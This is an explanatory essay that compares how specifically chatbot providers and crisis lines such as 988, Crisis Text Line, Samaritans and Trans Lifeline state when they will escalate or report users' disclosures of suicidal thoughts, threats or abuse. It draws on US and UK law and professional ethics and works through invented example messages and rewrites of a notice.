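# How Specifically Mental-Health Chatbots Should State Their Reporting and Escalation Triggers

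## What a trigger statement is and where its standard phrases come from

A trigger statement is the text in which a chatbot's provider tells users which words or actions, called triggers, would lead it to act outside the conversation. The provider's response may range from having a staff member read the exchange to making a report to the police. Trigger statements are relevant to general chatbots like ChatGPT as well as dedicated mental-health products, because people bring suicidal thoughts, violent thoughts and accounts of abuse to both. A statement may fill a whole page or a single sentence of a privacy notice, and its wording may be as broad as "risk to yourself or others" or as narrow as a list of named situations. How specific it should be is an open question. Detail could help users know what to expect, but it could also help some of them avoid a safety response.

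Suppose a woman who cannot sleep tells a chatbot that some mornings she wishes she had not woken up, and that she could kill her brother for what he did to her as a child. The privacy notice she accepted contains this (invented) sentence: "We may share your information if we believe there is a risk of serious harm to you or others." She learns little from it beyond the fact that sharing is possible. She cannot tell whether a wish not to wake up counts as a risk of serious harm, or whether anyone would take the remark about her brother literally. "We" could be a program or a person. "Share" could mean a message to her husband, a call for an ambulance or a file sent to the police, and she does not know whether anyone would tell her first. The provider's staff may already have read what she wrote, since that would not ordinarily count as sharing.

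### From flag to outcome

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in enough detail to serve as an example. Software first checks what users write and do, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that compare files with the digital fingerprints of known material. A detection signal is anything these tools react to, whether a word, a pattern or a score.

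Trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying phrase but miss the intent behind it. They may dismiss the case, treat it as a breach of the company's policies, or pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses what OpenAI calls "structured criteria". This human review is already a step outside the conversation, so whatever leads to it is a trigger, even if the reviewer quickly closes the case and the user never hears of it.

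Some outcomes involve no reviewer and send nothing outside the chat. When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom), according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

Other outcomes involve someone the user knows. If a parent has linked a teenager's account to their own, OpenAI may alert the parent when software and reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, but it does not share the conversation. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar opt-in scheme for adults. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that may point to a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that the contact may get a notification and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then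 look at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

A notice that mentions calls to emergency services without saying whether the user or the provider would place them omits important information. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it planned to offer one-click access to emergency services, which leaves the decision to the user. A provider that places the call itself makes that decision for the user and may send strangers to their home.

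OpenAI applies a different test for telling the police. It notifies law enforcement when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and does not mention warning the user first. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, recounts press reports about one such referral. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who also objects that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

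Most enforcement doesn't go nearly that far. The company closes the account or takes some other action directly against the user, and the user can appeal.

### Criteria, signals and practice figures

A provider could publish three different kinds of information about this path. The first is its criteria, meaning the tests it says it applies, such as whether a user has stated a plan to kill a particular person. The second is its detection signals, which are the phrases, patterns and scores that make the software pick out a conversation. The third is figures on practice, such as how many conversations its staff read, how many they referred and how often they were wrong.

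The woman in the example mainly needs the criteria. Someone trying to evade the software would gain more from the signals. The figures help anyone checking whether the provider does what it has announced. A provider can give any of these without the others, so a demand that it "disclose its triggers" is ambiguous until someone specifies which.

Review signals and referral criteria also apply at different stages, and a trigger statement can easily hide the gap between them. The signals largely determine which conversations a human reviewer reads, and the referral criterion determines which go to the police. Cautious software will probably flag many users who come nowhere near meeting the referral criterion, so a provider that publishes only that criterion leaves out the step that affects more users. The criterion may also be loose. OpenAI calls its own "flexible" because a user may pose a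 risk without ever stating the target, means and timing of an attack.

There are still few figures on referrals in practice. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not break the number down by country or agency, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or give the number of arrests or a figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including any of these details.

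OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments between January and June 2026. This figure counts cases in which an authority approached the company, not referrals, in which the company approaches an authority. A user who wants to know how often a conversation leads to a police report needs the referral figure and would be badly misled by the number of emergency requests.

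### "Danger to self or others"

The broad phrases that providers use are older than chatbots. "Danger to self or others" comes from civil commitment law, which allows a state to hold a person in a psychiatric facility without a criminal charge. In California, section 5150 of the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967 allows police officers and certain professionals to take a person into custody for up to 72 hours of evaluation if a mental disorder makes that person a danger to themselves or others. The phrase is vague there too, but the law limits how long the person can be held, specifies who may detain them, and provides for an examination.

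The Supreme Court of California gave therapists a related duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him. Officers detained Poddar, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

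The court first ruled in 1974 that therapists had a duty to warn, then reheard the case and in 1976 adopted a wider duty to protect. Once a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents "a serious danger of violence to another", the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else, depending on the facts. Lawyers use the term "standard" for a norm like this, whose application is left to later judgment.

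The duty in *Tarasoff* concerns only danger to other people. The "self" half of the phrase comes from commitment law and from an exception to the therapist's privilege. That exception, which the Supreme Court of California quoted in the same opinion, covers a patient "dangerous to himself or to the person or property of another". So a chatbot notice that refers to danger to yourself or others combines tests that had different legal effects. Commitment law allows the state to confine someone, the exception permits a disclosure, and *Tarasoff* obliges a therapist to act.

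They also called for different degrees of certainty. The same court had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit a person as a mentally disordered sex offender. In *Tarasoff* it distinguished that ruling because a warning, unlike commitment, does not take away the patient's liberty. A provider that uses one phrase for every outcome, from a message to a relative to a police referral, leaves out how certain it must be before each one.

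The phrase has been doubted since the duty began. Psychiatrists' organisations told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to predict too much of it. The majority accepted this difficulty but held that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result only because the therapists had in fact predicted the killing, asked what professional "standards" there could be for a prediction that professionals make so badly. The majority held therapists to the ordinary skill and care of their profession. A chatbot company can hire clinicians to advise on hard cases, as OpenAI does, but its reviewers have no comparable shared practice for interpreting a vague phrase.

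### "Danger of death or serious physical injury"

This phrase comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that restricts when companies may hand over the contents of their users' communications. OpenAI (2026) uses it almost word for word in its policy on government requests for user data, which is written for law-enforcement officers rather than users.

According to *Internet Law 2005* (2005), section 212 of the statute that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 added the emergency exception to the Act. An archived government copy of *§ 2702. Disclosure of Contents* shows that this version let a provider disclose if it "reasonably believes" that an emergency involving "immediate danger" of death or serious physical injury required it. Congress removed this wording in 2002, according to the amendment notes at Counsel Stack. The current text, as FindLaw reproduces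 it, requires the provider to believe "in good faith" that there is an emergency involving danger, and omits the word "immediate". Both changes give a user less to go on. An outsider can test whether a belief was reasonable by looking at the facts, but good faith depends mainly on whether the belief was honest.

This provision is an exception to a prohibition, so it only describes what a provider *may* do. A company that copies the phrase into its trigger statement tells users what the law permits without telling them when it will act. For example, the exception covers danger to "any person", which includes a suicidal user, but OpenAI stated in 2025 that it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

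The danger also doesn't have to appear in anything the user typed. Police searching for a kidnapped child might ask for a suspect's data because of what a witness told them. OpenAI requires the officers to describe the emergency and explain why there is no time for ordinary legal process. These are sensible conditions for an emergency disclosure, which is the release of data without a court order because someone's life or safety is thought to be at stake. But they do not help the woman in the example work out which of her words would trigger a disclosure.

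### What therapists must tell their clients

Therapists also use broad phrases, but their profession requires them to explain what they mean. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), in force since 2017, requires psychologists to discuss the relevant limits of confidentiality and the foreseeable uses of what they learn (Standard 4.02). They must do this at the start of the relationship, unless that is not feasible or would be harmful, and again as new circumstances warrant. Psychologists who offer services electronically must also inform clients of the risks to privacy. Standard 3.10 requires informed consent in reasonably understandable language. Standard 4.05 allows disclosure without consent only when the law mandates it, or permits it for a valid purpose such as protecting the client or others from harm.

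A separate standard on consent to therapy, 10.01, calls for informing clients "as early as is feasible" and giving them the chance to ask questions. Barnett (2023), in *Being Informed About Informed Consent*, treats consent as a process that continues through treatment, partly because a person in crisis may not take in everything at a first session. He recommends documents at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, and cites a study in which consent forms averaged grade 10.6. One of his cautionary examples is a psychotherapist who, much like many privacy notices, puts the details on a website and leaves confused clients to educate themselves, telling them it is their job.

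The code does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. "Relevant limits" is itself a standard, and a therapist could probably satisfy it with a sentence about danger to self or others. For work with adolescents, Barnett goes further and suggests giving representative examples: the therapist will tell the parents about dangerousness but will keep the teenager's complaints about them private. If the wording is vague, the client can ask what it means, and the therapist who answers is the one who will apply it. A chatbot user can ask the chatbot the same question, but the answer comes from a model, not the reviewers.

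The APA is revising its ethics code. The 2024 draft of *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* would add "any disclosures required by law" to what psychologists must tell clients early on. The revision was still under way when the APA scheduled a session on it for August 2026, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

These duties generally do not apply to chatbot providers. The APA's code binds psychologists, not software companies, although the draft would ask psychologists who help create such technologies to make reasonable efforts to align them with the code's core principles. The *Tarasoff* duty rests on the special relationship between patient and therapist. Without such a relationship, the common law, as the Supreme Court of California restated it, imposes no general duty to control another person or to warn those in danger. The court found on that ground that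 even the officers who had detained Poddar did not owe Tarasoff a warning. A court might find a special relationship between a chatbot company and its users, and a provider that employs licensed clinicians is already in a different legal position. Some legislatures have begun to write duties specifically for chatbots.

Conversations with a chatbot also lack the therapist's privilege, for a similar reason. Privilege is the right to keep a communication out of legal proceedings, and in California it protects what passes between a patient and a psychotherapist. It generally doesn't cover messages to a company's chatbot, and OpenAI will give US authorities the content of conversations in response to a valid warrant, even when there is no emergency. A user who reads "danger to yourself or others" in a chatbot's notice may recognise the phrase from therapy, where it is roughly true that everything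 short of such danger stays private, and assume the same is true of the chatbot.

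## The parts of a trigger statement, from vague to specific

A provider could write its trigger statement in one sentence: "We may act if there is a risk to yourself or others." That leaves many questions open. Which harms count, and who would suffer them? How likely must the harm be, and how soon? What evidence does the provider need, and does software or a person decide? Whom does the provider tell, and what does it tell them? Does it warn the user first? Does "may" mean "will"? Is there anything that never leads to action?

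Six invented messages make it easier to see what depends on the answers:

- "Some mornings I wish I hadn't woken up."
- "I used to cut myself at university, but I haven't for years."
- "Everything is ready. I'm going to end my life tonight."
- "I could kill my boss for making me redo that report."
- "Mark Ellis ruined my life. On Saturday I bought a gun."
- "My husband hits our son when he's been drinking."

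A user who has read only the one-sentence statement might expect some response to the plan for tonight and to the gun, but she couldn't tell what it would be. She could only guess about the other four.

### Describing the danger

"Harm" could mean a death, a bruise or a lost job, while "death or an injury that needs hospital treatment" excludes most of that range. Wording matters for the message about cutting because services disagree on how closely self-harm is tied to suicide. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* (Williams, Kloess and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 staff from three UK helplines and online counselling services. Some services did not treat self-harm as an immediate risk of suicide, and one helpline called it "passive" rather than "active" suicide. A notice that mentions only "self-harm" could cover an old habit, a fresh wound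 or an attempt to die.

"A person we can identify" is narrower than "others", which could mean anyone. The boss is probably identifiable even without a name, as Tatiana Tarasoff was. A threat to a school may be aimed at no one in particular, so *Section 2305.51* of the Ohio Revised Code, which limits therapists' liability for their patients' violence, counts every potential occupant of a threatened building as identifiable. "Others" also leaves open who would do the harm. In the last message it is the husband, not the user. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel note in *Necessary Secrets* that every US state and Canadian province has a mandatory reporting law for child abuse, so a user who knows this from therapy may expect a chatbot's provider to report it too. A provider that means only violence by the user should write "if you might hurt someone".

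The phrase "a risk" sets no minimum, since nobody's risk is zero. Few providers could honestly replace it with a percentage, but they could explain what they compare the user with. *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation* distinguishes risk status (a person's risk relative to other people) from risk state (the person's risk relative to their own baseline). Someone who cut herself at university may have a raised risk status for years without being in unusual danger today. The wording "if you are at risk" could cover her, but "if your recent messages suggest that you are in much more danger than usual" would not.

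Time limits work similarly. Without one, the plan for tonight and the message about the gun, which gives no date, could both count. "Imminent" leaves the reader to decide how soon is soon enough, while "within the next 24 hours" clearly includes the plan and excludes the message.

The last part of describing the danger is saying what evidence counts. If the trigger is "if we believe," the provider can rely on anything, including the user's tone or a misreading. Users can check their own words against a trigger such as "if you tell us whom you intend to harm, and how or when." Some notices combine the two and lose this benefit. A therapist's clause in Law Insider's *Threat to Health or Safety* covers "a specific threat of imminent harm" to another person, then adds any case in which the therapist believes there is a clear, imminent risk of injury to someone. A client who has made no threat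 therefore can't be sure the clause doesn't apply.

### Describing the response

"We" is a vague way to say who decides. If a notice instead says "Software picks out the conversation and a trained member of staff decides", the man who is angry with his boss knows that somebody who understands exaggeration will see his remark before the police do, and that a stranger may read it. The notice can also name the kind of person who decides. In the crisis chat service that *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (2025) analyses, a volunteer who spots a high risk of suicide consults an on-call supervisor, who is a licensed mental health professional, and the two decide together whether to involve the police or a child protection bureau. A notice could explain this in one sentence.

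A trigger statement can name the recipient vaguely, as "appropriate parties", or specifically, as "the police" or "your emergency contact". Even "emergency services" can mislead. One helpline worker told Williams and colleagues that it is overwhelming for a caller who was told to expect an ambulance to see four police officers and two paramedics arrive. Another called the police "quite a blunt instrument" for someone who is suicidal, but knew of nothing better. A user who would welcome a paramedic may be frightened of the police, so a notice should mention both if both may come.

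A trigger statement can describe the information passed to the recipient as vaguely as "relevant information" or as specifically as "your name, your location and a one-sentence summary". A mother who reports her husband's violence may have told the chatbot other things that she wouldn't want in an official file. The Ohio Revised Code gives a closed list of what therapists tell the police when alerting them to a threat: the nature of the threat and the identities of the patient and each potential victim.

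"We may notify you" doesn't commit the provider to a warning, while "we will tell you in the chat before we call" gives the user a chance to object, ask for a different kind of help, or leave. The helpline staff thought it important to be open about what details they stored, the limits of confidentiality and whom they would call. They often explained this once a caller began to show suicidal distress, and some callers then begged them not to involve the police. With the message about the gun, warning the user first could put Mark Ellis in more danger, so a provider may need to decide separately for each trigger whether to give a warning.

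The verb in a trigger statement can be "may" or "will". The Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code* allows a professional to tell medical, mental health or law enforcement personnel about "a probability of imminent physical injury" to the patient or others. A 2021 Texas bill specified that such exceptions create no duty to disclose. A company knows its own policy, so when it borrows "may" from such a law, it is often just withholding that policy. But "will" can be untrue. None of the helplines could send help without basic details such as a name and location, so an accurate promise would be "we will call if we know where you are".

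Finally, a provider can state what never triggers action. In a health privacy proposal published in January 2021, for example, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said that a diagnosis of depression or anxiety does not by itself make someone a threat. A chatbot provider could write that it never contacts anyone merely because a user wishes she were dead. Without that sentence, the woman who wishes she hadn't woken up has to infer from what the notice omits that she can safely say so, and she may not trust her inference.

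### Three legal thresholds

Lawmakers have faced the same choice of wording in laws for clinicians. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* counts 37 US states with statutes on the duty to protect, which began with *Tarasoff*. Some statutes refer to imminent danger and others to serious danger, and not all require a specific threat.

Under section 43.92 of California's Civil Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to protect people from a patient's violence only if the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". The section sets no time limit, doesn't require the patient to have a weapon, and doesn't cover suicide.

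The federal test comes from the privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health-information law that binds healthcare providers and insurers but not most general chatbots. Section 164.512(j), in the online federal regulations (eCFR), allows disclosure if the provider believes in good faith that it is needed to prevent or reduce "a serious and imminent threat", whether the danger is to one person's health or safety or to the public's. The recipient must be reasonably able to help. The test covers suicide and does not require a statement from the patient. The rule also presumes good faith if the belief rests on the provider's actual knowledge or on a credible account from someone who appears to know.

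Ohio's test is the most detailed of the three. It requires an explicit threat to kill a clearly identifiable victim or to inflict "imminent and serious physical harm" on one. The threat must have been communicated by the patient, or by a relative or acquaintance with reason to believe that the patient means it. The therapist must also have reason to believe that the patient has the intent and ability to carry it out. Even then, alerting the police is only one of four permitted responses. The therapist may instead arrange emergency hospitalisation, arrange another form of hospitalisation, or draw up a documented treatment plan and seek a second opinion on it.

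HIPAA permits a disclosure, while the two state laws limit when a therapist can be sued for doing too little. Their wordings also give different results for the six messages. The plan for tonight meets only the HIPAA test. The remark about the boss probably meets none. The husband's violence falls outside both state tests because he isn't the patient, and it would meet the HIPAA test only if further violence were serious and imminent enough.

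The message about the gun is the hardest case because it names a person and a weapon but contains no explicit threat. A Californian therapist might well read a serious threat into it, and a therapist applying HIPAA could consider everything else she knew about the patient. Ohio requires an explicit threat, which seems to exclude this message. Ohio's wording gives patients the most guidance, but it is also the most likely to miss a dangerous man who chooses his words carefully or doesn't say much.

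Ohio's detailed test also requires judgment, because someone has to decide whether the patient really has the intent. *Common law versus statute* lists Ohio among 14 states that explicitly make the therapist's judgment part of the test.

### Technical words that stay vague

In *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat*, HHS leaves "serious" and "imminent" undefined, though both sound like terms a profession has defined. The department defers to health professionals' judgment and says it would not second-guess a belief held in good faith.

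The 2021 proposal would have replaced "imminent" with "reasonably foreseeable", because HHS was concerned that providers who couldn't tell precisely how imminent a harm was might stay silent for fear of a penalty. The test would have been whether a provider in a similar position *could* believe that serious harm was reasonably likely, even if most would not. This would have made disclosure decisions easier for clinicians to make but harder for patients to predict. The rule still contained "imminent" in August 2026.

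Researchers define "imminent" very differently. The crisis-chat study counts a probable suicide attempt within "hours to days" as imminent. *Exploring the Objective Signs of Imminent Suicide Risk in Psychiatric In-patients*, which examines the records of 18 patients who died by suicide, counts signs from the 14 days before the fatal attempt. Staff at the UK helplines had no agreed meaning. Most of them looked for a suicide plan with a specific timeframe, which could include a plan to die on a birthday three months away.

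The best measurement of this kind of disagreement concerns another phrase, "reasonable suspicion," which is the threshold at which US laws commonly require doctors to report child abuse. For *Reasonable suspicion* (2005), 1,249 Pennsylvania pediatricians imagined examining an injured child and marked how probable abuse would have to be before their suspicion became reasonable. Of these, 35% chose a probability between 10% and 35%, while 15% chose at least 75%. Answers did not differ markedly with experience.

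The doctors also stated how high abuse would have to rank among the possible explanations for the injury before they would report it, and 85% of them contradicted their own first answer. Many required a probability of 50% to 60% but would also have reported abuse if it were only the fourth or fifth most likely explanation. Those answers are inconsistent, because an explanation that probable must rank first. The abstract questions may have caused some of this confusion, and the same doctors might agree more about a real child. But specialists don't seem to do much better. *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting* (Levi and Whitehead, 2008) surveyed members of an international honor society for experts on child abuse and found that their thresholds also varied widely.

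The participants in these studies were all professionals applying terms from their own field. Chatbot users have no training in these terms and never see past decisions, so they probably differ at least as much in how they interpret them, although none of the studies tested lay readers. Replacing "risk" with "serious and imminent risk" makes a notice sound stricter without telling users what counts as that kind of risk. Stating a number of hours or giving an example would help more. The crisis-chat study illustrates imminent risk with the message "I am on my way to the bridge now", which most people would understand without a definition.

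### Four rewrites of one sentence

The rewrites below add detail to the original sentence in four steps. The policies in them are invented, and a real provider might choose 48 hours instead of 24 or leave reports about children to the user.

The first rewrite names the harm and the people:

> We may act if we believe that you might kill or seriously injure yourself or someone else.

This makes the old self-harm and the remark about the boss look safer to mention. It also no longer covers the boy whose father hits him, because the user isn't the one who might hurt him. The original did cover him, at least on a literal reading, and an author who only meant to clarify it might not notice the change.

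The second rewrite explains what "act" means:

> If we believe that you might kill or seriously injure yourself or someone else, our staff may call an ambulance or the police.

The third adds evidence, a time limit and a commitment:

> Software picks out some conversations for our staff to read. If you tell us you intend to end your life within the next 24 hours, and we know where you are, staff will call an ambulance or the police. If you threaten to kill or seriously injure a person we can identify, and tell us how or when, staff will report it to the police.

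The fourth deals with the remaining parts and with the cases that the third handles badly:

> Software scans conversations for talk of suicide, self-harm, violence and abuse. Our staff may read any conversation it picks out, even if you were joking or describing the past. If you tell us that you intend to end your life within the next 24 hours, or have already begun, and we know where you are, staff will tell you that they are calling emergency services, then call and give your name, your location and a one-sentence summary. Police may come as well as an ambulance. If you threaten to kill or seriously injure a person we can identify, and tell us how or when, staff will send the police your name and the messages concerned. They will do the same without a threat if they have strong reason to expect an attack, for example because you name someone you blame and say you have just bought a gun.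 In either case, they may not tell you first. If you tell us that someone is hitting a child, staff will tell you they are going to report it, then pass on what you said to child protection services. We never contact anyone on our own initiative only because you wish you were dead, harmed yourself in the past or are angry with somebody.

The words "on our own initiative" are there because a court can still order the company to hand over a conversation. The table shows what a careful reader could predict from each version.

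| Message | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite | Fourth rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish not to wake up | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably no call | No outside contact; staff may read it |
| Past self-harm | Unclear | Probably no action | Probably no call | Probably no call | No outside contact; staff may read it |
| Suicide plan for tonight | Some action likely | Some action likely | Ambulance or police likely | Ambulance or police, if location known | Emergency services, if location known; user told first |
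| Angry remark about boss | Unclear | Probably no action | Probably no call | Probably no report | No outside contact; staff may read it |
| Named target and new gun | Some action likely | Some action likely | Police likely | Probably no report | Police report, perhaps without warning |
| Child being hit | Unclear | Probably no action | Probably no call | Probably no report | Child protection report; user told first |

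Adding detail to a notice can mislead some users. The man with the gun would reasonably conclude from the third rewrite that nobody will report him, since he has threatened no one. If staff report him anyway, the notice will have misled him, which the vaguer versions did not do. A provider that publishes a list of triggers must either keep to it and accept that it will miss some dangerous people, or admit that it may report people for reasons not on the list.

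The fourth rewrite still relies on a standard, "strong reason to expect an attack", much like the wording the exercise began with. Staff could disagree about it, as the pediatricians did about "reasonable suspicion". The example beside it reduces this problem by showing roughly how much evidence the provider has in mind. A man who only complains about Mark Ellis can see that his case is much weaker than the example.

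The fourth rewrite has more than 200 words, compared with 12 in the original, and a person in distress may not read it. It also requires the provider to settle questions that the original let it avoid. For example, the provider must decide whether it reports child abuse before it can write the sentence about the child.

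## What crisis lines and chatbots now tell users

Crisis lines had to decide how to word these disclosures long before chatbot companies did, and four of them have done so in different ways. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of independent crisis centres that Vibrant Emotional Health administers. Crisis Text Line connects people in the United States with volunteer counsellors by text message. Samaritans answers calls, emails and online chats in the UK and the Republic of Ireland, and Trans Lifeline is a US hotline whose operators are all trans. Their counsellors can ask what an unclear remark means, but callers still want to know beforehand what they can safely say. According to Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?*, one of the most common questions from callers is "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?"

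### When suicidal thoughts lead to a call

988 Lifeline wrote its most detailed text, the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), for its centres rather than its callers. The policy requires counsellors to ask everyone who makes contact about suicide, and to carry out a safety assessment if someone has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days. Counsellors may send emergency services without consent "only as a last resort", when the person is at imminent risk and still unwilling or unable to make themselves safe, or has already begun an attempt. In those cases the centre must request a dispatch, with or without consent.

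A companion document, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024), defines imminent risk. The counsellor must believe that the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves "in the very near future" if nobody acts. One basis for that belief is that the person has stated a desire and an intent to die and can carry it out. A friend's report of such a statement can also count, so the trigger can be something the person never told the counsellor.

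Callers could check most of this definition against what they have said, though "very near future" is hardly more exact than "imminent". The guide's examples help more. Someone who has swallowed pills that they believe could kill them has clearly begun an attempt. Someone standing on a bridge or holding a gun may be at imminent risk, but the counsellor must try to make them safer before sending anyone.

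The public versions are shorter than the staff policy and differ in what they leave out. 988 Lifeline's FAQ answer *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* recommends contacting emergency services only if harm is "imminent or in progress" and the counsellor and caller can't agree on a less invasive plan. These are both of the staff policy's main conditions. 988 Lifeline's confidentiality statement, updated in August 2026, includes only the first and allows sharing information whenever there is "imminent risk of harm to you or to someone else".

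Suppose the man with a plan for tonight agrees to give his pills to his sister and stay at her house. The FAQ answer would lead him to expect that nobody will come, but the confidentiality statement leaves this uncertain.

Local centres add their own wording. Missouri 988's *Crisis Services Policy* states that the service "may notify emergency services or law enforcement" if it believes a user is at imminent risk of harm, and that sentence doesn't mention trying anything else first. A caller who has read the national pages may therefore reach a centre with a different notice.

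Crisis Text Line gives users nearly all of 988's staff test in one sentence. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated in July, says the service might share a texter's information with emergency services if, for example, their messages show the "intent, desire, and ability" to die by suicide, they plan to act soon, and they are unwilling or unable to calm the situation safely. The policy also says, "Just saying 'I'm feeling suicidal' does not necessarily mean we'll contact emergency services." The word "necessarily" weakens this, but the woman who wishes she hadn't woken up would still learn that her remark alone probably won't bring an ambulance.

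She would have to read past the summary at the top of the policy, which mentions only sharing that is necessary "to help prevent death or serious injury" or to meet legal requirements. She would also have to open the policy rather than Crisis Text Line's *Terms of Service* (2024), which tells users to call their doctor or 911 in a medical emergency but doesn't tell them when the service itself would call someone.

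Samaritans, by contrast, says on its undated safeguarding page that it might tell someone else if it feels that a caller is "unable to make decisions". For adults, it gives the examples of not understanding the risks, not remembering the situation they are in, and losing consciousness during the call. This exception to confidentiality applies to all children.

This test depends mainly on the caller's capacity to decide, whereas the American tests depend on how near death is. An adult who calmly says he has everything ready to kill himself tonight and refuses all help meets 988's test for an involuntary dispatch but doesn't clearly meet the Samaritans test. If he has already taken an overdose and passes out on the phone, he meets both. People may find it hard to judge their own capacity, because someone in a severe crisis can be certain he is thinking clearly. The three examples reduce that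 problem by describing conditions that are fairly easy to picture.

Trans Lifeline has the simplest rule. It calls the authorities in "only" three circumstances: the caller asks it to, there is a credible threat to a third party, or the law on suspected child abuse and neglect requires it. A suicidal caller therefore knows that nobody will come unless she asks. Trans Lifeline can state its rule this clearly because it has given up the option of sending help to a dying caller who doesn't want it. A provider that wants to keep that option can't use the same wording.

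### Threats and accounts of abuse

The same services write much less about violence towards others. 988's long definition of imminent risk covers only suicide, and its public pages apply the word "imminent" to harming other people without explaining what it means there. Neither the man who says he could kill his boss nor the man who bought a gun after Mark Ellis ruined his life has an example to compare himself with. 988 is more specific about threats against its own network. In its *Terms of Service*, 988 Lifeline warns that it may give a caller's details to the authorities over a threat to a crisis centre, an office or someone affiliated with them.

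Crisis Text Line's phrase "death or serious injury" can cover a victim other than the texter, but the accompanying details are all about suicide. Trans Lifeline's "credible threat to a third party" sets no time limit or minimum harm, and the hotline doesn't explain what makes a threat credible. Read strictly, the phrase excludes the message about Mark Ellis, as Ohio's statute does, though an operator who heard the message might disagree.

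Samaritans describes its reporting rules across several documents. Its central privacy statement, last updated in November 2025, allows it to report "a suspected criminal offence" when it has identifying information (Samaritans, 2025). Such an offence could be assault or shoplifting. Samaritans also warns that it may report to the police people who threaten its volunteers or staff.

All four services are clearer about child abuse, probably because the law specifies what many of them must report. Crisis Text Line says it may have to make a report if a texter mentions that a child under 18, or a disabled, dependent or elderly adult, "has experienced abuse or neglect". It may ask for the affected person's name, address and date of birth, which the texter can refuse to give. Samaritans may contact other services about an identifiable child or adult at risk, "after discussion with you". The woman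 whose husband hits their son would learn from any of the four that a report is possible.

These texts are less helpful to adults who were abused as children. The woman in the first example, who is angry with her brother over what he did to her when she was a child, is now an adult. 988's terms refer to a minor who "is being abused", and the present tense seems to exclude her. Crisis Text Line's "has experienced" refers to a child under 18, which probably excludes her too, but she might not feel sure enough to rely on that. One sentence about past abuse would answer her question.

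### Lists with exceptions of their own

These notices often qualify their details with an open-ended clause. In its terms, 988 reserves the right to give identifying information to authorities "at our sole discretion and as required by law". The cases it lists "include, but are not limited to" imminent risk of death or serious injury, abuse of a minor or an elder, and threats to its centres. Anyone who uses the text or chat service must accept these terms each time, though they are much vaguer than the instructions given to counsellors.

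Crisis Text Line follows its helpful examples with a list of other reasons for sharing a texter's identity. These include protecting the "interests, rights, safety, or property" of the organisation and its workers, and enforcing its terms, which prohibit harming others or trying to. A texter who reads both the notice and the terms could conclude that even a minor threat might lead to disclosure as a breach. The clause looks like standard legal protection against fraud and lawsuits, and the service may never use it to identify someone over a threat, but texters can't learn that from the notice.

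A list can also sound more complete than it is. Inner South West London Samaritans' *Privacy Statement* covers people who receive extra support from the branch, which is an independent charity. The branch writes that it will "never" pass their information to another organisation, except in seven situations:

- a call about terrorism or a bomb
- a court order
- work with a partner organisation, with the caller's consent
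- a direct request from the caller
- an ambulance for someone who can't decide for themselves
- a threat to volunteers
- misuse of the service

The list has no entry for a child at risk, although the central charity gives this as an example of when it can't guarantee confidentiality. Further down, the statement also allows the branch to disclose personal information when a regulator or the police ask for it, or to prevent or detect crime. A caller who trusted the word "never" would be wrong about both. The gaps may exist because the statement is old; it still cites the Data Protection Act 1998, which the UK replaced in 2018. Gaps are more harmful in a list like this than in a vague notice, because the list gives callers a reason to stop wondering what else might be disclosed.

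Trans Lifeline has a similar problem when it shortens its policy. *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* tells readers that if they call Trans Lifeline in a crisis, it won't call 911 or the police "unless you explicitly ask us to". A caller who read only that sentence would not know about the exceptions for threats and child abuse.

### Who comes, and what the caller can expect

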